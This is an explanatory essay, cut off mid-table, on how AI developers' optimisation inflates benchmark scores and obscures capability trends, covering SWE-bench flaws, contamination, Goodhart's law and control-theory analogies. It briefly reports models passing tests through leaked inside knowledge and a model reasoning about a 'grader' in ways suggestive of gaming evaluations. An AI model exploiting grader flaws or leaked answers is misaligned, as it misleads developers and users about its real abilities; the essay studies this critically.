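# Why Benchmark Trends Can Mislead When AI Developers Optimize for Them

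## Benchmarks, capability and how developers raise scores

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare AI models. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and forecasters use trends in those scores to judge how fast AI is improving. The companies also track scores during development and adjust their work to raise them. Rising scores therefore reflect both what AI can do and developers' efforts to raise the scores. How much anyone can infer from the trend depends on how benchmarks work and what developers can do to raise a score.

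### A coding benchmark

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, has 500 tasks. Each task comes from a real bug report or feature request that a human programmer has already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the request and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the request. Two sets of tests, which the model never sees, then run on the result. One set fails on the old code and passes if the change works, and the other checks that the change hasn't broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026.

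Capability is what a model can do on the whole class of tasks that a benchmark stands for. Here that class is something like "fixing and extending software", which includes other languages, private code, and requests that nobody has written down clearly. The benchmark's 500 tasks come from 12 public projects and are not a random sample of that class. The score is evidence about capability, but even an accurate score can lead to a wrong conclusion about it.

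A benchmark reaches its ceiling when models have nearly solved it and it no longer separates them. For SWE-bench Verified, that ceiling was probably below 100%. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests, for example, require a function name that the request never mentions. The flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a very able model with no inside knowledge might well score no higher than about 84%. Yet a later model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes, a parameter that the tests required but the request did not. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

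### From the score back to training

The simplest picture of AI progress is that causation runs one way. Developers add computing power, better algorithms and data, which raise capability, and higher capability raises benchmark scores. In this picture, measuring capability doesn't affect it, just as reading a rain gauge doesn't affect the rain.

Developers also respond to a benchmark score by changing what drives it, perhaps by buying more data of a kind the model handles badly or by training for longer on skills where a rival is ahead. Engineers call this a closed loop because the measured result feeds back into the process that produces it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed evaluations can affect research priorities.

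Scores can rise very fast in such a loop. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor that OpenAI had recommended to other developers, the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks reject correct solutions, while others test so little that an incomplete fix passes, so it isn't obvious whether the flaws raised or lowered scores overall. It is also unclear from the two percentages how much of the rise came from general improvement and how much from work on this kind of task.

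Developers have at least six ways to raise a score, and they differ in what else they raise.

| Means | What the developer does | What rises |
|---|---|---|
| Broader training | Trains on more and more varied material, or with a better method | Capability, and the score with it |
| Benchmark-adjacent training | Trains on material that resembles a benchmark's tasks without containing them | The score; capability in some cases |
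| Reinforcement learning on similar tasks | Lets the model attempt tasks that a computer can grade, and strengthens whatever earned a pass | The score; capability in some cases |
| More computation per answer | Lets the model reason for longer or make several attempts | The score; capability too, for users who pay for the same budget |
| Better tool set-ups | Improves the software through which the model reads files, runs code and checks its work | The score; capability too, for users who have the same tools |
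| Selection | Chooses which model version to test and which results to publish | The score only |

The two kinds of targeted training are hard to judge. A model that has trained on thousands of resolved Python requests will get better at resolving Python requests, which is a real ability that is useful to customers. But the benchmark cannot show whether the model also gets better at the rest of software engineering, because the benchmark's tasks resemble the training material.

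Reinforcement learning makes this worse for anyone who builds tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pointed out in a January post on the limits of its own measurements that anything a computer can grade automatically can also serve as a training environment. To write gradable tasks that do not overestimate real-world performance at all, a test builder essentially has to make more realistic environments than the AI companies make for training, "which is hard". METR's November 2026 update found models weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. These results fit the concern, but they don't prove that training on gradable tasks caused the gap,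 since judgment may simply be harder for these systems.

Extra computation and better tools are less suspicious, because a model that thinks for longer really can do more. They cause trouble mainly in comparisons over time. If this year's model is allowed much more computation than last year's was, part of the difference between their scores comes from that extra computation. Tool set-ups also vary. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff choose a set-up for each new model by trying it on a small group of practice tasks before scoring the model on a larger group.

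Choosing which results to report doesn't change the model a user gets. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, acknowledges that developers may choose the results that make their models look best, and runs its own evaluations to offset this. It also reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimize for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models. If so, the capability gap between open and closed models is wider than benchmark scores indicate.

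### Combining many benchmarks into one index

Most benchmarks reach their ceiling within months or a few years, so no single one covers a long stretch of progress. Epoch AI's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability number for each model, which it estimates from the model's scores on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that each score follows the formula

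score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that belongs to the benchmark. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

When C equals D, the score is 50%. On a benchmark with α = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A model two units above scores 88%, three units 95%, and four units 98%. Equal steps in C therefore add 23 percentage points, then 15, then 7, then 3, as the score approaches its ceiling of 100%. The slope α depends on how similar in difficulty a benchmark's tasks are. If they are all about equally hard, α is large, and a small gain in C takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. With α = 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88% instead of 73%.

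Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and α, which can't be observed directly, by finding the values that together best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be placed on one scale if enough other models link their benchmarks.

The C in this formula is a general tendency to score well on the benchmarks in the collection, which is narrower than capability in the ordinary sense. If developers inflate many of those scores at once, C rises too, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The formula also reduces every skill to one number, which doesn't fully account for how models score. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166 on the index against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on the software benchmarks alone. Ho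 and colleagues had found something similar in older models. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark with images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. They read this as weak evidence that the companies optimize for different things.

### METR's time horizon

People also often plot METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's performance in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with 50% success.

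To measure a model's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For some tasks, especially long ones, it estimates the time instead. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as the human time grows. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The formula for the curve is nearly the same as the ECI formula, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of C and the logarithm of the human time in place of D. Kwa and colleagues give a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

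Models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do, so that figure does not mean that o3 could work alone for 110 minutes. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so the figure does not imply a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

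Time horizons have ceilings too, because a test suite contains only so many long tasks. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours early in 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Technical choices also affect the estimates more near the ceiling. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in its curve-fitting had cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take humans far longer.

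### Why the order of models is safer than the distances

Most of these scales have no natural unit. In the ECI formula, doubling every C and D and halving every α leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does adding the same amount to every C and D. So someone has to choose a unit and a zero. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of an old benchmark called WinoGrande, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. The public index now sets GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. Because the zero is a choice, these numbers don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

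This much is harmless, just as either Celsius or Fahrenheit works for temperature. The S-curve is a bigger problem. Ho and colleagues chose the logistic function because it is simple and roughly matches how scores behave, and they assume it has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from shifting and stretching. That choice determines how much capability a rise from 95% to 98% represents compared with a rise from 50% to 73%. A different S-curve could fit the scores about as well and keep the models in much the same order, but change the distances between them.

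Equal ratios of human time need not be equal steps for an AI, although minutes and hours look like a better unit because they exist outside the model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR-style data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for the models. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

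The same improvement can look like a revolution or like ordinary progress, depending mostly on the scale. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. In hours, that increase was larger than all the progress from the first computers up to Opus 4.5, but it was only about 1.3 doublings. When Epoch AI launched its index, the ECI, one doubling corresponded to roughly 5 points. At that rate, the increase would be worth 6 or 7 points, or about half a year's progress, since Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. These sizes are all approximate because METR's error bars are wide.

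The ranking of models is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. If one model beats another on most benchmarks, it will probably stay ahead under any reasonable choice of curve or unit, unless the two are very close or have different specialities. It is therefore fairly safe to infer that a model with a higher score is better, but claiming that models improved twice as much this year as last year requires assumptions beyond the scores themselves.

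Even a scale with perfect units would leave two problems, because developers respond to the scores. The score may become a worse measure of the capability, as Goodhart's law predicts for any measure that becomes a target. And if developers adjust their efforts to keep scores rising steadily, much as a thermostat regulates a room's temperature, the trend may hide its causes.

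## How a score can rise without the capability

Score inflation occurs when a benchmark score rises more than the capability it is meant to measure. Suppose a new model scores 80% on a mathematics benchmark where its predecessor scored 60%, but on newly written questions of the same kind and difficulty, the new model scores 70% and its predecessor still scores 60%. Half of the 20-point rise then comes from better mathematical ability, and the rest is inflation. An inflated score can still reflect progress, and it does not imply that anyone cheated.

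In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) compared models' accuracy on GSM8K, a popular set of school-level word problems, with their accuracy on about 1,200 new questions commissioned to match it. Accuracy was up to eight points lower on the new questions, according to *SHELF* (2026), a later paper on bibliographic benchmarks.

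### Routes to an inflated score

The most direct way this happens is contamination, in which a benchmark's own tasks get into the training data. This can happen by accident, because developers train on text from the public web, which includes many benchmarks. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for contamination in four public base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training. They gave each model some solved examples and a benchmark question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with the next questions in the test, word for word and with the correct answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, together with the official solutions, and even copied the typo "examble".

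Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first of the four models to last, while DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. The adjustment is harsh, since a model could have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. It leaves ERNIE with 3.66% on HumanEval, which can't be a fair estimate of its programming ability. Recall of the leaked questions therefore added at most 16.6 points to ERNIE's average, and probably less. But the method also misses any question that a model has seen and does not recite.

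Hidden tests can leak as well. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at the command line, requires a four-part harmonisation in the style of Bach. Its tests check that each voice stays within a certain range, but the instructions don't mention the ranges. When Qin and colleagues prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to list its instructions, the output included all four ranges. An automatic judge flagged apparent hidden rules in the model's output during normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

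Developers filter their training data to remove benchmark questions, but most filters look for matching strings of text. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a benchmark question in different words. They found at least one for every task in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test drawn from CodeForces programming contests. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these reworded duplicates. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two Nvidia models, describes a better filter that also searches for paraphrases and translations. It removed 20,671 training samples, which matched questions in 22 of the 30 benchmarks that the developers checked.

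Even with clean data, a developer can inflate a score by choosing between versions of a model. The Nemotron report mentions that the same benchmarks are used to monitor training and choose which saved version to keep. If ten equally good versions each have an 80% chance of solving any one of 500 tasks, luck gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. The best of the ten will score nearly 83% on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Luck matters less with real models, which solve some tasks every time and others never, but developers may also compare far more than ten versions.

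Selective publication is similar, except that the developer chooses between results. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, describes a week in September when published scores alone would have made Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 look like the best model for multi-step coding, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie did not accept that ranking and complained that companies publish such scores with very little information about the prompts, tools and sampling behind them. This leaves room for selection but doesn't prove it happened. Some of these choices hardly matter. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows that leaving out 16 troublesome tasks changes another model's score by just 0.1 points. But scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its tools and token limits in February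 2026.

Finally, a model can pass by exploiting a flaw in the grader, the program or person that marks its work. The projects in SWE-bench Verified come with a record of every later change, including the human fix, so Epoch AI deletes that record and cuts off network access to stop models from looking up the answer. Training on automatically graded tasks might encourage such behaviour. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by the biology software company LatchBio, reports that Kimi-K3 kept reasoning about a "grader" even on tasks that had none. On most of the company's biology tests, the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, although its coding scores matched those of newer models. This is weak evidence that its coding scores are inflated, because a model can be better at coding than at biology, and thinking about a grader is not the same as fooling it.

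### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways a measure can diverge from a goal when someone optimises the measure.

In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest measurement also selects for favourable noise. The best of ten equally good models leads only because of noise, so its score of 83% would fall back to about 80% on a fresh set of equally hard tasks.

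In the extremal variant, a relationship that held over the ordinary range breaks down at unusually high values. If one model solves 60% of SWE-bench Verified and another solves 20%, the first is almost certainly the better programmer. Above 80%, many of the remaining tasks have faulty tests that a model can pass only with a lucky guess or inside knowledge, so extra points are much weaker evidence of programming ability.

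In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, a capability raises the benchmark score, but developers can also raise the score in ways that don't improve the capability. A model that has practised answering multiple-choice questions will do better on a multiple-choice test of world knowledge without knowing more about the world. Memorising the answers is a more extreme example.

The adversarial variant requires people with conflicting aims. Customers want the most capable model, but each company wants its own model to rank first, so it has a reason to publish its most flattering results. The other three variants can occur without a conflict of interest. Even an honest developer who keeps whichever version scores higher will get some inflation from the regressional variant.

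### Training material that resembles the test

Benchmark-adjacent training is harder to detect than contamination, because the training data contains no test questions to find. AI researchers often call it "benchmaxxing". Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, a paper at the ICML conference in 2026, studied it by training models of several sizes with and without such material. For each model they compared accuracy on the benchmark with accuracy on a matched set of questions that the training did not target. Their Inflation Score measures how much the added data widens the gap between the two:

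Inflation Score = (B₁ − H₁) − (B₀ − H₀)

B is accuracy on the benchmark and H is accuracy on the matched set. The subscript 1 marks the model with the added data, and 0 marks the same model without it. If the added data raises B from 50% to 70% and H from 48% to 55%, the Inflation Score is (70 − 55) − (50 − 48), or 13 points. The other 7 points of the benchmark gain also appear on the matched set. Subtracting the original gap corrects for any small difference in difficulty between the two sets.

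Thankaraj and colleagues found that training on synthetic data similar to a benchmark can inflate a score as much as training on the test itself. A developer could therefore remove every copy of the benchmark from its training data and still get a score just as inflated.

They also rewrote GSM8K as Factory-GSM, which keeps the steps of each solution but changes the setting. In an invented example, a question about a farmer who collects 16 eggs, uses 7 and sells the rest for $2 each might become one about a machine that makes 16 parts, of which 7 are faulty. The arithmetic is the same, so a model that has learned to reason through such problems should do about equally well on both versions. The models with benchmark-adjacent training did substantially worse on the rewritten questions, which suggests they had learned shortcuts specific to GSM8K.

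An audit of 46 open-weight models showed similar patterns. It connects the laboratory result to models that people use, but it is weaker evidence about causes because outsiders can rarely retrain a model without the suspect data to observe B₀ and H₀ directly. Thankaraj and colleagues had some success detecting narrow specialisation by comparing gradients, the changes that a piece of training data would make to a model's internal settings. This worked better than comparing the texts' meanings, though still imperfectly.

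### Giving every model the same practice

Developers often prepare for benchmarks in more ordinary ways, such as adding question-and-answer material to the training data or choosing their mix of data by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call all such uses of knowledge about a test "training on the test task". They consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but worry that some models get more of it than others, which makes comparisons unfair.

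They tested 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and divided the models into those from before and after November 2023. Around then, developers' reports began to mention practices of this kind. To compare old and new models fairly, they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

where A is accuracy and C is the amount of computation that went into general training. Random guessing would give a score of r, and c marks the point at which models begin to beat it. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, α is the slope, and ε is noise. The number of interest is θ, the average lead of a newer model over an older one with the same amount of computation. It came to 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

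Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Newer models' lead over older ones, which had looked like a large improvement in training methods, shrank to half a point on each benchmark, a difference that was not statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the extra training, presumably because newer ones had already been trained on plenty of similar material.

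Two further experiments strengthen that explanation. When the researchers gave the extra training to only some of the older models, those models led the rest by 9 and 22 points, leads much like those of the newer models. The leads disappeared once all the older models had the training. The researchers also tested ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks on which newer models had no lead. These benchmarks normally score a model by the probability it assigns to each possible answer, without showing it the list of options. When the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, a lead appeared. Since the questions had not changed, the newer models had probably become better at multiple choice rather than memorised the answers.

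The remedy corrects for unequal preparation. Score inflation changes a trend's slope only if it grows or shrinks over time. Here preparation had increased, so a chart of MMLU scores at a fixed amount of computation would have shown seven points of progress, while the adjusted scores show almost none. The adjustment can also change a trend's shape. Some abilities seem to emerge suddenly once models reach a certain size, but with enough practice on the task, smaller models begin to show them too and the jump gradually disappears.

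The result doesn't show that AI had stopped improving. Models trained with more computation still scored higher after the adjustment, and the result covers only base models of up to 70 billion parameters from several years ago. The adjustment might also hide a real improvement. If a newer model is better partly because its developers taught it to answer questions well, its users benefit from that training, but giving the older model the same training removes the difference from the comparison.

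Giving every model equal practice also doesn't show how well any of them would do on tasks unlike the test. A model that has memorised particular answers will probably keep that advantage even after the others have practised. Equal practice is hard to arrange, because outsiders usually can't retrain the leading closed models, and 100,000 realistic software projects are much harder to collect than 100,000 multiple-choice questions.

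### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

In SWE-bench Verified, contamination pushed scores up while faulty tests held them down. Experts had already reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks, with three people checking each one, to select the benchmark's 500. Yet OpenAI found serious flaws in most of the hard tasks it audited. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution and so rejected other correct ones. In another 18.8%, they checked for things the task description did not mention. For example, one task came from a code change that fixed three separate problems, but its description covered only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two.

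To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. All three could recall some of the original fixes or descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the exact fix when given only a task's identification number. These results showed that the models' training data included some of the tasks, and OpenAI reports that models trained on the tasks are more likely to solve them. But OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added, so the evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world software development.

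The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% could reflect a large improvement or none. About 82 of the 500 tasks were flawed, which leaves about 418 sound ones. If neither of the leading models passed any flawed task, they solved about 90% and 97% of the sound ones. The failure rate on sound tasks then fell by more than two thirds in six months, although the published scores suggest a fall of less than a quarter. But if the earlier model passed no flawed tasks and the later one passed 31 through inside knowledge, the number of nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, then both solved about 89% or 90% of the sound tasks and there was no progress. The truth probably lies between these extremes.

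A plateau can therefore mislead as much as a rise. When scores leveled off near 80%, people might have concluded that progress in AI coding was slowing, but the models may have been running out of tasks they could pass without inside knowledge.

SWE-Bench Pro, the successor that OpenAI recommended, had less contamination. OpenAI's checks found some, but no model could reproduce a complete fix. However, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Its AI-assisted review identified 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and human engineers identified 249. Even by the lower count, only 531 tasks were sound, yet the best score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. At least 56 of those passes must therefore have been on tasks that OpenAI considers broken. Models may have passed these tasks because the tests were lax or because they correctly guessed unstated requirements. Broken tasks can't account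 for all of the rise from 23.3%, but the final score is not a reliable measure of how much software work the models could do.

Such flaws also occur outside coding. Epoch AI reports errors in 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and now rescales the old scores. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. A second score on the sound tasks in SWE-bench Verified would have helped show whether the plateau was real.

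### Telling practice from inflation

Training a model for a benchmark may also teach it the real skill, just as practising for a driving test usually teaches people to drive. Spiesberger and colleagues found evidence both for and against this. They trained Olmo 3 on either exact or reworded copies of half the tasks in a benchmark, then tested it on the original tasks from both halves and on a related benchmark.

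| Training material | Score on the copied half | Score on the other half | Score on a related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of MBPP tasks | 46% → 63% | 46% → 49% | 55% → 49% |
| Reworded MBPP tasks | 46% → 55% | 46% → 54% | 55% → 67% |
| Reworded MuSR tasks | 66% → 86% | 66% → 86% | 28% → 29% |

Training on exact copies of the Python exercises in MBPP mostly helped the model with those exercises. Training on reworded versions helped it almost as much with exercises it had not seen as with those it had, and raised its score on HumanEval, a different set of short programming problems, by nearly 12 points. The reworded exercises seem to have been useful practice, at least for short Python programs.

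On MuSR, by contrast, which tests reasoning about short stories, training raised scores by 20 points on both halves but made no clear difference on TrueDetective, a separate set of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, since the model had learned something general about MuSR tasks that did not carry over to similar reasoning elsewhere. However, Olmo 3 did little better than guessing on TrueDetective, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show a modest improvement.

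The obvious check for inflation, writing new questions in the style of the old ones, can catch memorised answers but may miss a skill that works only on that type of question. The half of MuSR that the model had not seen was effectively a set of new questions, and the score on it rose as much as on the copied half. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model already scores well above chance. If training builds a broader skill, the second score should rise too.

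Another check is to alter familiar tasks. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code in 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs. When Qin and colleagues ran both versions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. They interpret these drops as a sign of overfitting to the original tasks. But the changes may also have made the tasks harder for any programmer, and the two models dropped by similar amounts. The evidence that the original scores were inflated would be stronger if models that had never trained on anything like DeepSWE scored equally well on both versions.

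The most direct evidence would come from training the same model with and without material similar to the benchmark, then testing both versions on tasks unlike that material. For the leading closed models, only their developers can do this.

How well a skill needs to transfer to unfamiliar tasks depends on what someone wants to infer from the score. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that developers might train on every common kind of task, in which case poor transfer would matter less in practice. A company that wants ordinary Python bugs fixed may do well with a model trained on that task. But a forecaster who uses the same scores to predict when AI will manage work it hasn't been trained for needs evidence that the skill transfers.

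## Why a regulated variable stops revealing its causes

Suppose a benchmark has no score inflation, so every extra point reflects extra capability. A forecaster who wants to extend the trend still needs to know what is causing it, because the trend will probably last only as long as its causes do. The usual way to find causes is to see which things change together. If progress depends on general research, for example, scores should rise more slowly when research slows down. But this check can fail when a developer adjusts its other efforts to keep scores rising steadily.

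### A room with a thermostat

A regulated variable is a quantity that a person or device measures and keeps near a chosen value, called the reference. In a heated room, the temperature is the regulated variable, and the reference might be 20 °C. A disturbance is anything other than the heating that affects the temperature, such as cold weather or a crowd of people. The lever is what the thermostat changes to keep the room near 20 °C, here the heat from the furnace. The gain is how strongly the lever responds to a gap between the temperature and the reference.

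Two equations describe the simplest version:

y = u + d

u = k(r − y)

Here y is the room's temperature, d is the temperature it would have without heating, and u is the number of degrees that the heating adds. The reference is r and the gain is k. The first equation is the physics of the room. The second is the thermostat's rule, which adds k degrees of heating for every degree by which the room is too cold. Substituting the second equation into the first gives y = k(r − y) + d, or (1 + k)y = kr + d, so the room settles at

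y = (kr + d)/(1 + k)

The heating therefore divides a disturbance's effect on the temperature by 1 + k. With a reference of 20 °C and a gain of 9, a room that would be at 10 °C without heating settles at 19 °C. If a cold snap lowers the unheated temperature to 0 °C, the room cools only to 18 °C, because the heating now adds 18 degrees instead of 9. Someone who saw only the indoor temperatures could hardly guess that the weather had turned ten degrees colder, although the fuel bill would show it. The economist Milton Friedman used a thermostat to make a similar point about central banks.

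Lehigh University's *ME 343* (2009), a lecture on control systems, compares this closed loop with an open one, in which the lever does not respond to the result and the disturbance has its full effect on it. The lecture also notes that feedback weakens a disturbance without anyone having to measure it. The thermostat has no outdoor thermometer and responds only to the gap between the room's temperature and the set temperature, so it works as well against an open window as against cold weather.

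In this simple design the room never quite reaches 20 °C, because the heating runs only while there is a gap. In an example from *Feedback Systems*, a standard textbook (Åström and Murray, 2020), gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave the result 50%, 33% and 17% short of the reference. The usual remedy is integral action, in which the lever keeps moving as long as any gap remains. If such a system settles, it settles exactly at the reference, so a lasting cold snap has no lasting effect on the room. But many real mechanisms leave a gap. Weinberger (2025) argues in *Homeostasis and Causal Control* that even the standard examples of feedback control do not hold their variables strictly constant.

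### The same arithmetic for a benchmark

Suppose a developer wants its score on a capability index with no ceiling to rise by 10 points with every release. General research contributes 8 points per release, and the developer makes up most of the shortfall with targeted effort, such as reinforcement learning on similar tasks. The regulated variable y is the rise per release, the reference r is 10, the disturbance d is the contribution of general research, and the lever u is targeted effort. The gain is 9, so the developer responds strongly to any shortfall. These numbers are invented, and real developers may respond much less.

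At first, general research contributes 8 points per release. The score rises by (9 × 10 + 8)/10, or 9.8 points, of which targeted effort contributes 9 × (10 − 9.8), or 1.8. Later, general research slows down and contributes only 2 points. The score then rises by (9 × 10 + 2)/10, or 9.2 points, of which targeted effort contributes 7.2. The contribution of general research has fallen by three quarters, but the score rises only 6% more slowly.

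Every point gained in this example could reflect real capability. If targeted training builds capability that carries over to other tasks, checks for score inflation would find nothing wrong, but the trend would still mislead anyone who took it as evidence that general research was going well. If targeted effort raises only the score, the trend is also inflated. Capability growth falls from 8 points per release to 2, while the published score still rises by more than 9.

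Access to the developer's records might mislead an analyst further. Each point of targeted effort adds a full point to the score, but the developer increases targeted effort in response to a shortfall, so it is highest when the score rises least. An analyst who plotted the rise in score against targeted effort would find that each extra point of effort goes with a rise 0.11 points smaller, and might conclude that the effort was useless or even harmful.

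In principle, an analyst could still detect the effect of general research, because the published rise always moves by a tenth as much as the contribution of research does. But luck also affects real scores. Suppose the contribution of general research varies between releases with a standard deviation of 2 points, and luck adds the same amount of variation to the published rise after the developer has finished adjusting. If targeted effort never changed, the correlation between research and the rise would be 0.71, and the analyst would need about 13 releases for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. When the developer adjusts targeted effort to compensate, the correlation falls to 0.10, and the analyst would need about 800 releases.

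Compensation also has limits. A developer may run out of money, or of suitable training tasks. Suppose targeted effort can add at most 6 points per release, while the contribution of general research falls by one point each time:

| Release | General research | Targeted effort | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.8 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
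| 5 | 4 | 5.4 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 3 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 7 | 2 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 1 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Over the first five releases, the contribution of general research halves, but the rise shrinks by only 0.4 points. Extending that pattern gives a rise of 9.1 points for the eighth release, while the actual rise is 7.0. General research declines at the same rate throughout. The pattern breaks because targeted effort reaches its lever limit, beyond which it cannot increase. After that, each point lost from general research reduces the rise by a full point, ten times as much as before. The column for targeted effort shows the limit approaching well in advance, but outsiders usually see only the last column.

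Åström and Murray describe this kind of failure in simulations of a car whose cruise control holds it at 20 metres per second. On a slope of 4 degrees, even a slow controller lets the speed drop by only about 1.3 metres per second. On a slope of 6 degrees, the throttle opens fully and stays there whatever the speed, which breaks the feedback loop. The car takes about 20 seconds to recover, then overshoots, because the controller's integral action has kept building up a demand for more throttle.

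### Kennaway's simulations

In the benchmark example the rise still moves in step with general research, though only slightly. With integral action even that relation can vanish. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a system in which the outcome is again the sum of lever and disturbance, y = u + d, but the gap determines how fast the lever moves:

du/dt = k(r − y)

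The gain was 100, so the lever could correct a sudden change in about a hundredth of a second. The disturbance drifted randomly and much more slowly, over about a second. The reference stayed at zero, and each run lasted 1,000 simulated seconds. With the controller running, the outcome varied only about one twenty-third as much as the disturbance.

| Pair of variables | Direct causal link | Correlation |
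|---|---|---|
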